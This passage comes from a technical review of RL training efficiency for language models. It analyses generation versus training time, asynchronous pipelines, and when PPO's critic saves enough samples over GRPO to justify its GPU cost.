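Several other settings also changed, so this is not a controlled comparison. The second stage had no drift penalty, so it needed no reference model. The 8B model also switched to 8-bit arithmetic for both generation and training, which shortens a step by 15% to 25%, according to the framework's documentation. These changes are too small to explain a 16-fold or 34-fold increase in generation time.

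Cheng and colleagues attribute most of the 30B model's generation time to a few very long responses. Its responses averaged about 3,700 tokens, but some reached the 16,384-token limit. Many of these were probably answers to programming problems. When the team tested the model on such problems before the second stage, 40% of its attempts reached the limit without producing a program. The team then removed the problems that the model never solved, so the proportion was probably lower during training.

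Long responses may not be the only reason. A response that used all 16,384 tokens and all 770 seconds would have averaged 47 milliseconds per token. Zhao and colleagues measured 15 milliseconds per token for a single response from an ordinary 8B model on A40 GPUs, which are older and slower. Either each decoding pass was slow in the Cantonese run, or some responses spent part of the time waiting for memory or tools.

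### The slowest response

Longer responses add tokens to both generation and training, but they raise generation's share of the time, mainly because response lengths vary. Near the end of generation, the GPUs work on only a few responses, but each pass still takes more than half as long as it did with a full batch. Training starts with all the responses finished, so it can keep the GPUs busy throughout.

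Zhao and colleagues measured both parts of this effect with Llama 3.1 8B on eight A40 GPUs. One pass took 24.41 milliseconds with 128 responses in progress and 15.37 milliseconds with one. The system therefore produced about 5,240 tokens per second with a full batch but only 65 with a single response.

These timings show roughly how much one long response adds to generation time. If all 128 responses have 2,000 tokens, generation takes 2,000 passes of 24.41 milliseconds, or 49 seconds. If one of them instead continues to 16,000 tokens, it needs another 14,000 passes of 15.37 milliseconds, or 215 seconds. The batch has 5% more tokens, so training takes about 5% longer, but generation takes 264 seconds, more than five times as long. The estimate ignores the growth of the KV cache, which would make the later passes somewhat slower.

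In Zhao and colleagues' mathematics data, 10.85% of responses were longer than 8K tokens and 2.18% were longer than 16K, which is an average of 2.8 responses longer than 16K in each batch of 128. As responses finished and fewer remained in the batch, each GPU's speed fell from 13.71 trillion arithmetic operations per second to 0.11 trillion.

They also report that only one response remained for 46% to 82% of generation time. This figure probably refers to each copy of the model separately, because their length data show that about three batches in four have at least two responses that reach the 16K limit, and those would finish at about the same time. Since generation took 64% to 82% of the step, only one response remained for between 30% and 67% of the whole step.

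The lengths of chat responses vary too. In one million conversations with 25 language models, Wang and colleagues found a median response of 378 tokens and a 95th percentile of 1,373, or 3.6 times as long. This ratio is similar to that of reasoning tasks, but the wait for long responses is shorter because even they end after one or two thousand tokens.

### Small batches and slow decoding

Generation can also be slow from the start if each copy of the model has few responses to generate. Wang and colleagues measured two copies at the same moment during generation and found that the one with 24 responses in progress produced 1,453 tokens per second, while the one with a single response produced 103. A system that divides a small batch among many GPUs therefore loses much of its decoding speed, even if all the responses have the same length.

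The run by Chen and colleagues spent 72.9% of its time on generation, even though its responses were short. Responses were limited to 1,024 tokens and 42% reached that limit, so the batch stayed fairly full to the end. A few long responses running after the rest had finished therefore cannot explain the generation time. Generation took an average of 77 seconds per step. If all 128 responses ran at once, they needed at most 1,024 passes, so each pass took at least 75 milliseconds on average.

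That is very slow for a 4B model. Li and colleagues profiled a run for *Unlocking the Critic* in which another 4B model generated 1,024 responses of up to 5,120 tokens in 181 seconds, or about 35 milliseconds per pass. That was eight times as many responses as in Chen and colleagues' run, yet generation took only 31% of the step. The high share in Chen and colleagues' run therefore probably reflects slow decoding on their hardware and software, and may not apply to the same training run elsewhere.

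### Many turns and waiting for tools

An agent alternates between writing and waiting for a result. In ALFWorld, Zhai and Wang allowed up to 30 turns per attempt and made eight attempts at each task, so one task could require 240 calls to the model. Their ordinary GRPO runs took 290 seconds per iteration with ten tasks. In a separate test without training, the attempts at one task took an average of 26.8 seconds. At that rate, the attempts at ten tasks would take 268 seconds, or 92% of an iteration, which is close to their estimate of about 95%.

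One GPU generated the attempts and the other trained the model. They ran in turn, so the training GPU was idle about 95% of the time.

The time for each attempt includes waiting for the environment's replies as well as decoding. ALFWorld is a text game, so its replies should be quick, but other tools can take much longer. If an agent runs a five-second test suite on each of 30 turns, that adds 150 seconds to the attempt, however fast the GPUs are. The engine can work on other attempts in the meantime, but only if enough of them are ready to continue. Training doesn't wait for the tools because their replies are already in the recorded text. Generation took about 80% of the estimated GPU-hours in Wei and colleagues' GRPO runs on long terminal tasks.

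Agents do not always have the highest ratio of generation time to training time. In *R3L*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) timed GRPO on ALFWorld and on mathematics problems, using two servers with eight H20 GPUs each.

| Model and task | Generation per step | Training per step | Generation ÷ training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, ALFWorld | 406 s | 88 s | 4.6 |
| 1.5B, mathematics | 343 s | 55 s | 6.3 |
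| 4B, ALFWorld | 714 s | 189 s | 3.8 |
| 4B, mathematics | 1,148 s | 121 s | 9.5 |

For both models, the ratio of generation time to training time was higher on mathematics than on ALFWorld. ALFWorld produced about two and a half times as many training tokens as mathematics, and training on it took about 60% longer. Generation on ALFWorld took only 19% longer with the 1.5B model, and 38% less time with the 4B model. So the total number of tokens predicts training time better than generation time. A few very long mathematics responses could explain the difference, but the timings do not include individual response lengths.

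These times cannot go into the table of shares, because the system generated and trained at the same time. Generation time also seems to include the reference model's scoring, since Shi and colleagues report that removing the reference model shortened it.

### Sparse models

A mixture-of-experts model has many sets of weights, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. This reduces arithmetic in both generation and training, but it reduces the reading of weights by less, because different responses use different experts.

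Generation should take a larger share of the time for sparse models than for dense models with the same number of active parameters, because reading weights limits generation while arithmetic limits training. The 30B model that Cheng and colleagues trained has 128 experts in each layer and uses eight per token, so a decoding pass for one response reads about 6% of the experts. If tokens chose experts evenly and independently, a pass over eight responses would read about 40% of them, and a pass over 48 would read about 95%. The pass over 48 would then read nearly all 30 billion parameters but do only as much arithmetic per token as a 3B model.

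In the first stage of the Cantonese project, the sparse 30B model took 39 seconds per step to train on eight GPUs, while the 8B model took 14 seconds on four. Both trained on 128 responses, so the 30B model used five and a half times as much GPU time, although it has less than half as many active parameters.

Communication and uneven loads probably account for much of this. The experts were spread over several GPUs, so tokens had to move between GPUs in every layer, and a GPU with popular experts could keep the others waiting. Earlier in the project, uneven use of the experts made several GPUs run out of memory. So although a sparse model does less arithmetic, it may not train faster, especially when each step processes little text.

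### Training passes and the critic

Extra training passes over each batch reduce the share of time spent on generation. In the 5,120-token profile from *Unlocking the Critic*, using four passes instead of one would reduce that share from 31% to about 12%. Chen and colleagues used one pass over each batch in all their GRPO runs, which keeps training short relative to generation.

Unlike extra passes, LoRA increases generation's share of the time. The backward pass still computes gradients for each layer's inputs, but it computes few weight gradients because the original weights are frozen. By the earlier count, training takes about 4PT operations instead of 6PT, while generation takes almost the same number as before. Several of the runs with high generation shares used LoRA, so generation would probably have taken a smaller share with full training of the same models.

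Training a critic also lowers generation's share of the total time, because it adds time to the rest of the run. Without its critic, the run with a 31% share would have spent 46% of its time on generation. A GRPO run can therefore seem to have slower generation than a PPO run, even if both take the same time to generate their responses.

### A rule of thumb in tokens per second

Whether generation takes longer than everything else depends on two speeds. Let T be the number of response tokens in a batch. Let D be the decoding throughput, which is T divided by the time from the start of generation until the last response is finished. Let L be the throughput of all the other work, including scoring, every training pass and any training of a critic. Generation takes longer when

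$$\frac{T}{D} > \frac{T}{L}$$

which is the same as D < L. Generation's share of the step is L / (D + L).

The number of tokens cancels out, so more text does not by itself raise generation's share of the time. Longer responses raise it only if they reduce D more than they reduce L, which happens when a few responses run longer than the rest.

In the second stage of the Cantonese project, the 30B model generated 192 responses of about 3,700 tokens per step, or about 710,000 tokens. The two throughputs were

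$$D = \frac{710{,}000}{770\text{ s}} \approx 920 \text{ tokens/s}, \qquad L = \frac{710{,}000}{119\text{ s}} \approx 6{,}000 \text{ tokens/s}$$

and the formula gives back the measured share of about 87%. Decoding would have to become six and a half times as fast before generation took no longer than the other work.

The same numbers give a rough estimate of the time a critic would add to this run, which had none. If the critic took as long as all the existing work outside generation, the step would take 1,008 seconds instead of 889, an increase of 13%. L would fall by half, and generation's share of the step would drop to 76%.

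D has to be the average speed over the whole generation phase. Benchmarks of inference engines usually measure speed with a full batch, which can be far higher than this average. In the earlier example with one long response, the full batch produced about 5,240 tokens per second, but the average was about 1,020. If the other work ran at 3,000 tokens per second, using the full-batch speed would suggest that generation takes less time than the other work, but generation would actually take 264 seconds and the other work 90.

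## What changes when generation and training run at the same time?

In asynchronous training, some GPUs generate responses while others train on earlier ones. A step then takes about as long as the slower activity, instead of the sum of both. When generation is slower, a critic adds no wall-clock time, although it still occupies GPUs that could have generated text. GRPO adds a separate delay because it cannot train on any response in a group until the slowest one is finished.

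### How asynchronous training works

A synchronous system stops generating while it trains. An asynchronous system divides its GPUs into a generation pool and a training pool, and both keep working:

1. The inference engines in the generation pool write responses and start new ones as others finish.
2. Each finished response receives its reward and goes into a buffer.
3. The training pool takes a batch from the buffer and updates the actor, which creates a new version of the weights.
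4. The inference engines pause briefly, load the new version and resume generating.

*Part II* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ROLL Flash, a system that runs generation and training at the same time. When new weights arrive, its engines can continue an unfinished response from where it stopped, so a long response may contain tokens from several versions of the weights.

Responses from an older version are no longer a fair sample of what the current actor would write. Training corrects for this with the old log-probabilities that the engines recorded, but the correction works less well as the two versions drift apart, so systems also limit the age of the responses. *DORA* (2026) writes the limit as

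$$v(\theta) - v(w_i) \le K$$

where v(θ) is the version now in training, v(w_i) is the version that generated response i, and K is the largest gap allowed. ROLL Flash counts from the version that started the response. With K = 2, its buffer never holds more than three batches, and Lu and colleagues found that a limit of 2 was enough for the highest throughput in most settings.

Asynchronous training needs separate copies of the actor for generation and training, as *HetRL* (2025) notes, and both must stay in GPU memory because they run at the same time. The critic isn't used for generation, so it belongs on the GPUs used for training.

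### The sum or the longer of two times

If T_gen is the time to generate a batch and T_train is the time for everything the training pool does with it, then

$$T_{\text{sync}} = T_{\text{gen}} + T_{\text{train}}, \qquad T_{\text{async}} \approx \max(T_{\text{gen}}, T_{\text{train}})$$

Suppose 40 GPUs are split evenly between generation and training, which run at the same time. Generating a batch of long responses takes 90 seconds. Scoring and training take 30 seconds for the actor alone and 60 seconds with a critic, so the step takes 90 seconds either way.

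If responses are short and generation takes only 20 seconds, the training pool is the slower one, and the critic lengthens every step from 30 to 60 seconds.

The critic seems to add no time in the first case only because the training GPUs would otherwise have been idle for 60 of every 90 seconds. Without a critic, ten GPUs could train the actor while the other thirty generated the next batch, and both would take 60 seconds. The table compares the even split with the best split for each run, assuming that doubling the number of GPUs always halves the time.

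| Responses | Generation + training GPUs | Step without critic | Step with critic | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 20 + 20 | 90 s | 90 s | 0% |
| Long | Best for each run | 60 s (30 + 10) | 75 s (24 + 16) | 25% |
| Short | 20 + 20 | 30 s | 60 s | 100% |
| Short | Best for each run | 25 s (16 + 24) | 40 s (10 + 30) | 60% |

Over 500 steps with long responses, the even split uses 500 GPU-hours with or without the critic, while the best splits use 417 with a critic and 333 without. A fair comparison therefore requires choosing the split separately for each method, as with placement in synchronous systems. Wei and colleagues also note that in their asynchronous terminal-agent runs, either pool can sit idle depending on how the GPUs are divided.

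If all 40 GPUs worked on each task in turn, the synchronous steps with long responses would also take 60 and 75 seconds. Running the two activities at the same time saves nothing when GPUs divide the work perfectly. The saving comes from the time that GPUs otherwise spend waiting for the longest responses. Lu and colleagues derive upper bounds that show this:

$$T_{\text{sync}} \le W + L, \qquad T_{\text{async}} \le W + \frac{L}{K+1}$$

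W is the time all the work would take if spread evenly over all the GPUs, and L is the time to generate the longest response. The second bound assumes the best split. With W = 60 seconds, L = 60 seconds and K = 2, the bound falls from 120 to 80 seconds.

A critic adds the same amount to W in both bounds. If it adds 15 seconds, the synchronous bound rises by 13% and the asynchronous one by 19%. Once the GPUs are well divided, asynchronous training can make the critic a larger share of the step because the step contains less waiting.

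### Measured gains with a critic and with groups

Asynchronous training more than doubled the speed of PPO with a critic in one direct comparison. *BRACE* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) trained a 30B sparse model to answer difficult questions by searching a fixed collection of documents. Responses ran to 32K tokens and included calls to the search tool. A synchronous step took 546 seconds and an asynchronous step took 219 seconds, which is 2.49 times as fast. Throughput per GPU rose by a factor of 2.30, from 58.6 to 134.8 tokens per second. Throughput is the fairer measure because the asynchronous steps seem to have processed slightly less text.

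Overlapping generation and training can at most halve the time, since running them one after the other takes no more than twice as long as the slower one alone. The rest of the gain most likely comes from generation engines that start new responses instead of waiting for the last ones in a batch.

ROLL Flash achieved a similar speedup with groups of samples. On mathematics with 128 GPUs, its throughput was about 2.1 times that of an ordinary synchronous system for an 8B reasoning model, and 2.24 times for an 8B base model with shorter responses. The largest speedup on agent tasks was 2.72 times, in ALFWorld, and the speedup on software engineering was 1.81 times. Part of these gains came from better scheduling, which a synchronous system can also use.

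The speedup depended heavily on how the GPUs were split between training and generation. With 32 GPUs for training and 8 for generation, asynchronous training was at most 25% faster than synchronous training. Moving eight GPUs from training to generation raised the gain to 64%. A critic makes such a move harder because it adds work for the training GPUs.

Lu and colleagues trained the 8B base model with GRPO and several related algorithms, allowing responses up to 2 or 8 model versions old. Final accuracy was close to that of synchronous training.

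### Waiting for the slowest response in a group

GRPO can't compute any advantage until it has the mean reward of the whole group. Suppose the actor is updated every two minutes, and in a group of eight responses, seven take four minutes each and the eighth takes twenty. With a critic, the system could train on the seven as soon as they finished, when the actor would be two versions ahead of the one that started them. GRPO has to hold them until the eighth finishes, when the actor is ten versions ahead. A system that discards responses more than eight versions old would lose the whole group.

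A few slow responses can delay many others. If 5% of responses are slow, about 30% of the fast ones share their group of eight with at least one slow response.

This delay makes the data older, but the inference engines can work on other groups in the meantime. Steps therefore take longer only if the training pool runs out of complete groups, or if the age limit forces the system to stop or discard responses. ROLL Flash reduces the delay by generating the responses of one group on different GPUs instead of on a single engine. For 64 prompts with 16 responses each, this cut generation time from 149 to 81 seconds.

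A critic can score each response separately, but it learns from responses written by earlier versions of the actor, so it predicts how well those versions would do. In the mathematics runs by Zhao, Xie and colleagues, the expected rewards of the old and current actors differed by 0.06 to 0.08 for much of training with ordinary PPO. Their correction to the critic's training targets kept the difference near 0.02 and, in the search task, added 1.5% to the step time.

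### SAO: one response per prompt

*Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces groups with a critic to avoid this wait. Its method, SAO, generates one response per prompt and can train on it as soon as it is finished. SAO ignores any token whose probability has changed too much since generation. In the mathematics runs, it kept tokens whose current probability was between 0.7 and 6 times the original.

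SAO pretrains the critic on a large set of responses. It then updates the critic twice for every actor update, which roughly doubles the critic's training time. It also freezes the critic's attention layers, because training them made the critic unstable.

The main experiments used Qwen3-30B-A3B, a sparse model, to solve mathematics problems with Python and to repair software. Per update, SAO used 128 prompts with one response each, and GRPO used 16 prompts with eight responses each. The GRPO runs in the table use the same method as SAO to ignore tokens.

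| Test | GRPO | SAO |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 93.5% | 97.3% |
| BeyondAIME | 70.8% | 74.8% |
| HMMT November 2025 | 84.0% | 88.3% |
| IMOAnswerBench | 70.0% | 74.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 27.0% | 29.8% |

Ordinary GRPO, without this treatment of tokens, collapsed after about 160 steps, so the improved GRPO is the more useful comparison. SAO outperformed the improved GRPO only after about 400 steps.

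Hou and colleagues also tried single responses without a critic, using the average of the last eight rewards for each prompt as the baseline, but this method reached only 79.8% accuracy on AIME 2025. The developers of GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters, used SAO in its agent training.

These results concern accuracy. Hou and colleagues report no step times, throughput or version gaps to support their argument that single responses reduce waiting and staleness.

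### Li2SAO: how much time dropping groups saves

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide the missing timings in *Li2SAO*. They could not obtain SAO's pretrained critic, so they built LiSAO, a version whose critic starts from the actor's weights. This critic was poor at first, and after 100 steps LiSAO was 9.9 percentage points behind GRPO on mathematics.

The second method, Li2SAO, starts with groups of eight responses per prompt. The actor learns from comparing the responses in each group, as in GRPO, while the critic learns to predict which ones will succeed. Training switches permanently to one response per prompt once the critic's predictions are good enough, or after 150 steps at the latest. It switched at step 142 on mathematics and at step 137 on a version of the task with a Python interpreter.

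All runs trained a 4B Qwen3 model for 500 steps on eight A800 GPUs, with 128 responses per step and a limit of 16 versions. Every run was asynchronous, so comparing them does not show the gain from asynchrony.

| Method | Training + generation GPUs | Mathematics | Mathematics with Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 4 + 4 | 51.5 h | 48.7 h |
| GRPO | 2 + 6 | 36.4 h | 39.6 h |
| LiSAO | 4 + 4 | 31.8 h | 35.5 h |
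| Li2SAO | 4 + 4 | 28.9 h | 33.1 h |

With the same 4 + 4 split, LiSAO took 19.7 hours (38%) less than GRPO on mathematics. Most of this difference came from the split, which gave GRPO more training GPUs than it needs without a critic. Moving two of them to generation cut GRPO's time by 15.1 hours. Compared with GRPO on its better split, LiSAO took 13% less time on mathematics and 10% less with Python, and Li2SAO took 21% and 16% less.

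These savings already account for the critic's work, so using a critic saved time overall here. Dropping groups made training 1.1 to 1.3 times as fast, while asynchrony made it more than twice as fast. The two figures come from different systems, and none of these studies timed groups and single responses both with and without asynchrony.

It is also unclear how much of the 10% to 21% comes from dropping groups. GRPO's mathematics responses became the longest later in training, and longer responses take more time to generate, so length may explain some of the difference. Length is a less likely explanation with Python, where LiSAO ended with the longest responses and still finished sooner than GRPO. But Li2SAO was faster than LiSAO on both tasks, even though it used groups for more than a quarter of its steps. Bai and colleagues point out that responses were still short during those steps,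 which explains why the groups did little harm but not why Li2SAO finished two to three hours earlier.

The evidence on staleness is stronger. GRPO trained on the oldest responses, and Li2SAO's average version gap fell sharply when it switched to single responses. Li2SAO trained a critic both before and after the switch, so the critic's presence cannot explain the drop. The plotted difference between GRPO and the other methods is about one version too large, because Bai and colleagues measured GRPO later in the process.

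Fresher data did not always mean higher accuracy. Averaged over AIME 2024 to 2026, LiSAO ended 1.7 points below GRPO on mathematics and 1.4 points above it with Python. Li2SAO ended 3.4 points above GRPO on mathematics and 2.8 points above it with Python. On SWE-bench Verified, with 30B models and 64 GPUs, Li2SAO solved 27.2% of the problems and GRPO solved 24.6% when training started from a general model. When training started from a coding model, they solved 54.2% and 52.8%. The test has 500 problems, so each of these percentages has a standard error of about two points.

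## How many samples must a critic save to pay for itself, and does it save them?

A critic as large as the actor is worth its overhead if training without it would take at least about 1.2 to 1.5 times as many responses to reach the same result. In matched runs by Wei and colleagues at Scale AI, GRPO needed roughly two to five times as many responses as PPO when batches were small and about the same number at the largest batch sizes.

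### The break-even ratio

Let g be the GPU time needed to generate one response, a the time for all the actor-side work on it, and v the time that the critic adds. A response then costs g + a + v with a critic and g + a without one. If the critic-free run needs r times as many responses, the critic is the cheaper choice when r(g + a) is greater than g + a + v, which is the same as

$$r > 1 + \frac{v}{g + a}$$

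In the 5,120-token profile from *Unlocking the Critic*, generation took 181 seconds, the actor's work and smaller tasks took 209, and the critic took 189. The break-even ratio is therefore 1 + 189/390, or about 1.5. Four training passes over each batch would raise it to about 1.7. For long agent tasks, if generation takes 80% of a critic-free run and the critic takes as long as the other 20%, the ratio is 1 + 0.2, or 1.2. All three ratios are calculated from one step's timings, and they give only the saving a critic has to achieve.

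The formula assumes that cost is linear, so that twice as many responses take twice as much GPU time. That is a fair assumption if the extra responses come from extra steps of the same size. If they come from a larger batch, they may cost less to generate, because the GPUs may have had room for more responses. Let m be the cost of generating one extra response as a fraction of the average. The condition becomes

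$$r > 1 + \frac{v}{mg + a}$$

When m is a quarter, close to what Li and colleagues at Tencent measured in their PPO runs between 256 and 1,024 responses, the break-even ratio rises from 1.5 to 1.7 in the first case and from 1.2 to 1.5 in the second. If generating extra responses added no time, the ratios would be 1.9 and 2.0. A critic therefore has to save more responses when the GPUs are partly idle during generation, because each response it saves would have added little time.

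### PPO and GRPO at equal batch sizes

Most comparisons of PPO and GRPO use a single batch size, so they cannot show how many fewer responses one method needs than the other. Wei and colleagues varied the batch size in steps of four across 96 language-model runs.

The mathematics experiments trained Qwen2.5-3B Base on 10,000 problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Each run made 800 actor updates and was repeated with three random seeds. The terminal experiments trained Qwen3.5-4B to run commands in a sandbox, where hidden tests on the final state of the machine set the reward. These runs made 200 updates each, with one seed.

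PPO sampled one response per prompt, while GRPO always sampled 16 on terminal tasks and up to 16 on mathematics, with fewer at the smallest batch sizes. A batch of 128 responses therefore covered 128 terminal tasks with PPO and eight with GRPO. Both methods used the same actor objective, which ignores tokens whose probability is less than half or more than five times what it was when they were generated.

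The PPO variants differed in how much they bootstrapped from the critic's predictions. α controls this through λ = 1 − 1/(αH), where H is the response length. At the first token of a long response, the weight on the actual reward is almost zero with α = 0.1, 14% with α = 0.5 and 51% with α = 1.5.

The table shows average scores on five mathematics tests and two terminal tests. The models scored 20.0% and 18.0% before training.

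| Task | Batch size | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.1 | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4 | 40.3% | 42.4% | 43.0% | 41.5% |
| Mathematics | 16 | 43.3% | 44.7% | 45.2% | 44.3% |
| Mathematics | 64 | 44.9% | 45.9% | 45.7% | 45.8% |
| Mathematics | 256 | 46.5% | 46.0% | 47.3% | 47.2% |
| Mathematics | 1,024 | 48.3% | 46.3% | 48.1% | 47.9% |
| Mathematics | 4,096 | 48.1% | 46.9% | 48.2% | 48.1% |
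| Terminal | 128 | 29.1% | – | 33.8% | 32.0% |
| Terminal | 512 | 32.9% | – | 37.5% | 38.8% |
| Terminal | 2,048 | 38.9% | – | 39.1% | 38.5% |

PPO led at small batch sizes in both settings, and its lead was larger on terminal tasks. At the largest batch sizes, GRPO tied with the two PPO variants that bootstrapped less and beat the one that bootstrapped most.

### How many responses the critic saved

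These scores also give an estimate of r. Every run in a setting made the same number of updates, so the ratio between two runs' batch sizes is also the ratio between their total numbers of responses. The next table estimates the batch size at which GRPO would have matched the score of PPO with α = 0.5, by interpolating between GRPO's scores on a logarithmic scale. It adds a third measure, the scores on 500 held-out terminal tasks from the same collection as the training tasks.

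| Test | PPO batch size | PPO score | GRPO batch size for the same score | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4 | 43.0% | 14 | 3.5 |
| Mathematics | 16 | 45.2% | 83 | 5.2 |
| Mathematics | 64 | 45.7% | 128 | 2.0 |
| Mathematics | 256 | 47.3% | 470 | 1.9 |
| Mathematics | 1,024 | 48.1% | 880 | 0.9 |
| Terminal, two tests | 128 | 33.8% | 630 | 4.9 |
| Terminal, two tests | 512 | 37.5% | 1,480 | 2.9 |
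| Terminal, held-out tasks | 128 | 56.1% | 220 | 1.7 |
| Terminal, held-out tasks | 512 | 66.6% | 1,100 | 2.1 |
| Terminal, held-out tasks | 2,048 | 69.7% | 1,740 | 0.8 |

The ratios are rough because GRPO's scores rise slowly with batch size, so a small error in a score causes a large error in the ratio. Changing PPO's score at batch size 16 by one standard error in either direction would change the ratio from 5.2 to 3.7 or 7.3. On the 500 held-out math problems that Wei and colleagues used to choose checkpoints, the ratio falls more smoothly, from 2.6 at a batch size of 4 to 1.5 at 1,024.

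Even so, the critic meets the threshold of 1.5 at every batch size up to 256 on mathematics, and at the two smaller batch sizes on terminal tasks. By the test averages, it falls short at a batch size of 1,024 on mathematics, and PPO and GRPO perform equally well at 2,048 on terminal tasks.

Other comparisons at small batches only partly fit this. The asynchronous single-response methods, which also train a critic on 128 responses per update, beat GRPO in most runs but not all. Wei and colleagues also cite *Learning without critics?* (2025) and *Turn-PPO* (2026) as finding PPO stronger than GRPO in longer control tasks and multi-turn agents.

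### Why the saving shrinks as the batch grows

A gradient estimate can be wrong because of noise or bias. Noise varies between responses, so it averages out over a large batch, but bias remains at any batch size. For example, if a critic consistently overrates long first steps and the actor's advantages rely on the critic's predictions, every response pushes the actor toward long first steps, whether the batch has 64 responses or 4,096.

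Bootstrapping therefore reduces noise but adds bias. A larger batch would also reduce the noise, but not the bias. GRPO avoids this bias but has more noise.

Wei and colleagues turn this into a formula about direction, since optimizers such as AdamW largely ignore the size of the gradient. They measure how closely a batch gradient points along the true gradient by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a right angle. The expected cosine for a batch of B responses is approximately

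$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + S/B}}$$

Here c is the alignment, the cosine between the method's average gradient and the true gradient. S is the noise scale (ν in the paper), the variance of the single-response gradient divided by the squared length of the average gradient. As B grows, S/B shrinks toward zero and the cosine approaches c but never exceeds it.

If PPO has both lower alignment and a lower noise scale than GRPO, PPO can lead at small batch sizes and GRPO at large ones. The two are equal at

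$$B^* = \frac{c_{\text{PPO}}^2\, S_{\text{GRPO}} - c_{\text{GRPO}}^2\, S_{\text{PPO}}}{c_{\text{GRPO}}^2 - c_{\text{PPO}}^2}$$

As an invented example, let PPO have an alignment of 0.8 and a noise scale of 280, and let GRPO have an alignment of 1 and a noise scale of 1,000. Then

$$B^* = \frac{0.64 \times 1{,}000 - 1 \times 280}{1 - 0.64} = \frac{360}{0.36} = 1{,}000$$

| Batch size | PPO's cosine | GRPO's cosine |
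|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| 1,000 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 10,000 | 0.79 | 0.95 |

The critic stops paying for itself well before this crossover. At a batch size of 100, GRPO needs about 200 responses to match PPO's cosine, which is a ratio of 2.0. The ratio falls steadily as the batch grows and reaches 1 at the crossover. To find where it passes the break-even ratio r, divide GRPO's noise scale by r in the formula:

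$$B_{\text{pay}} = \frac{c_{\text{PPO}}^2\, S_{\text{GRPO}}/r - c_{\text{GRPO}}^2\, S_{\text{PPO}}}{c_{\text{GRPO}}^2 - c_{\text{PPO}}^2}$$

With r = 1.5, the critic in this example is worth its overhead only up to a batch size of about 410, and with r = 1.2, up to about 700. Between those limits and 1,000, PPO still has the better gradient at the same batch size, but GRPO could match it with fewer resources by generating more responses. This extension assumes that an equal cosine means equal progress, which is only approximately true.

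Wei and colleagues tested the cosine formula directly only on two small simulated control problems, Pendulum and HalfCheetah, where about two million trajectories gave them a reliable estimate of the true gradient. They estimated c and S at a batch size of 65,536 and used those estimates to predict the cosine at six smaller sizes. The typical error was 0.003 on HalfCheetah and 0.015 on Pendulum. On HalfCheetah, PPO's alignment was always lower than GRPO's, and its noise scale was lower in 66 of 90 comparisons.

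Longer tasks had more noise. GRPO's noise scale on HalfCheetah rose from 144 with 5 actions per episode to 4,032 with 200. When PPO bootstrapped heavily on Pendulum, GRPO beat it at batch sizes of 4 and above in the shortest episodes, but only at 65,536 and above in the longest. The extra noise in longer tasks could also explain why GRPO needed larger batches to catch up on terminal tasks than on mathematics, though the two settings differ in many other ways.

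Most of the critic's benefit in the control problems didn't depend on bootstrapping. On a scale from 0 to 1, PPO with λ = 1, which uses the critic only as a baseline, scored within 0.004 of PPO with α = 1.5 at every batch size. The mathematics runs are consistent with this, since GRPO clearly overtook only the most heavily bootstrapped variant.

The formula also assumes a fixed critic, but in training the critic learns from the same batches as the actor. In Li and colleagues' PPO runs at Tencent, the actor's gradient shrank as the batch grew, as expected when noise averages out. The critic's gradient stayed about the same size and was much noisier. They leave the reason to later work, but the result suggests that a batch size that suits the actor may not suit the critic.

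### Checking the GPU-hours

The strongest claim for the critic is that PPO with a batch size of 128 matched GRPO with a batch size of 512 on terminal tasks, scoring 33.8% against 32.9%. Over the run, PPO used 25,600 trajectories and an estimated 91 GPU-hours, while GRPO used 102,400 trajectories and an estimated 342 GPU-hours.

The 91 hours leave out the critic's pretraining, which took about 50 GPU-hours. Including it changes the comparison as follows:

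| | PPO, batch size 128 | GRPO, batch size 512 | PPO as a share of GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 91 | 342 | 27% |
| With critic pretraining | 141 | 342 | 41% |

PPO still needs less than half the compute, so the omission alone doesn't overturn the result. The choice of test matters more, because the two methods did not match on the 500 held-out tasks. PPO scored 56.1% with a batch size of 128, and GRPO scored 61.5% with 512. GRPO would have reached 56.1% at a batch size of about 220. If its compute is proportional to batch size, that would take about 146 GPU-hours, nearly the same as PPO's 141 including pretraining.

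At a batch size of 512, PPO, which uses a critic, does better than GRPO on the same held-out tasks. GRPO would have needed a batch of about 1,100, or 730 GPU-hours, to match PPO's 66.6%. PPO would take about 364 GPU-hours, scaled up from 91, or 414 with pretraining.

The strongest claim for GRPO is that it matched both PPO variants at a batch size of 2,048 with 18% to 29% less compute. This is correct at equal batch sizes, but PPO with α = 1.5 had already reached a test average of 38.8% at a batch size of 512, almost the same as GRPO's 38.9% at 2,048. By the test averages, that smaller PPO run was a better use of compute than any of the runs at 2,048. The held-out tasks contradict this, with 62.3% for the smaller PPO run and 70.8% for GRPO. With one training run per setting, we can't tell how much of the disagreement comes from chance. The standard errors for terminal tasks cover repeated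 testing of the same model, not repeated training.

Fixing the number of training steps may exaggerate how many samples the critic saves. GRPO could use more responses only through larger batches, and the actor's learning rate was the same at every batch size. When the GRPO runs at Tencent doubled the batch size without changing the learning rate, they needed 67% more responses, so comparing a small PPO batch with a large GRPO batch at the same learning rate probably puts GRPO at a disadvantage. A fairer test would also train GRPO at a batch size of 128 for more than 200 steps, to see whether it reaches PPO's score with fewer than four times as many responses.

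GRPO may have had a further handicap on terminal tasks. When all 16 trajectories in a group got the same reward, the system dropped the group from the loss and didn't replace it. A batch of 128 trajectories had only eight groups, so losing three or four would leave just four or five to learn from. Wei and colleagues otherwise followed a training recipe that replaces dropped groups with newly sampled ones. Doing this would improve GRPO's updates but require generating more trajectories.

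The GPU-hours are estimates. For terminal tasks, Wei and colleagues assumed that each H100 generated 1,583 tokens per second, the highest speed they reached when replaying 192 trajectories. The comparison therefore assumes that generation time grows linearly with the number of tokens. The estimate leaves out idle time, evaluation, checkpointing and the sandboxes' processor time. That processor time grows with the number of trajectories, so including it would favor PPO at the smaller batch size.

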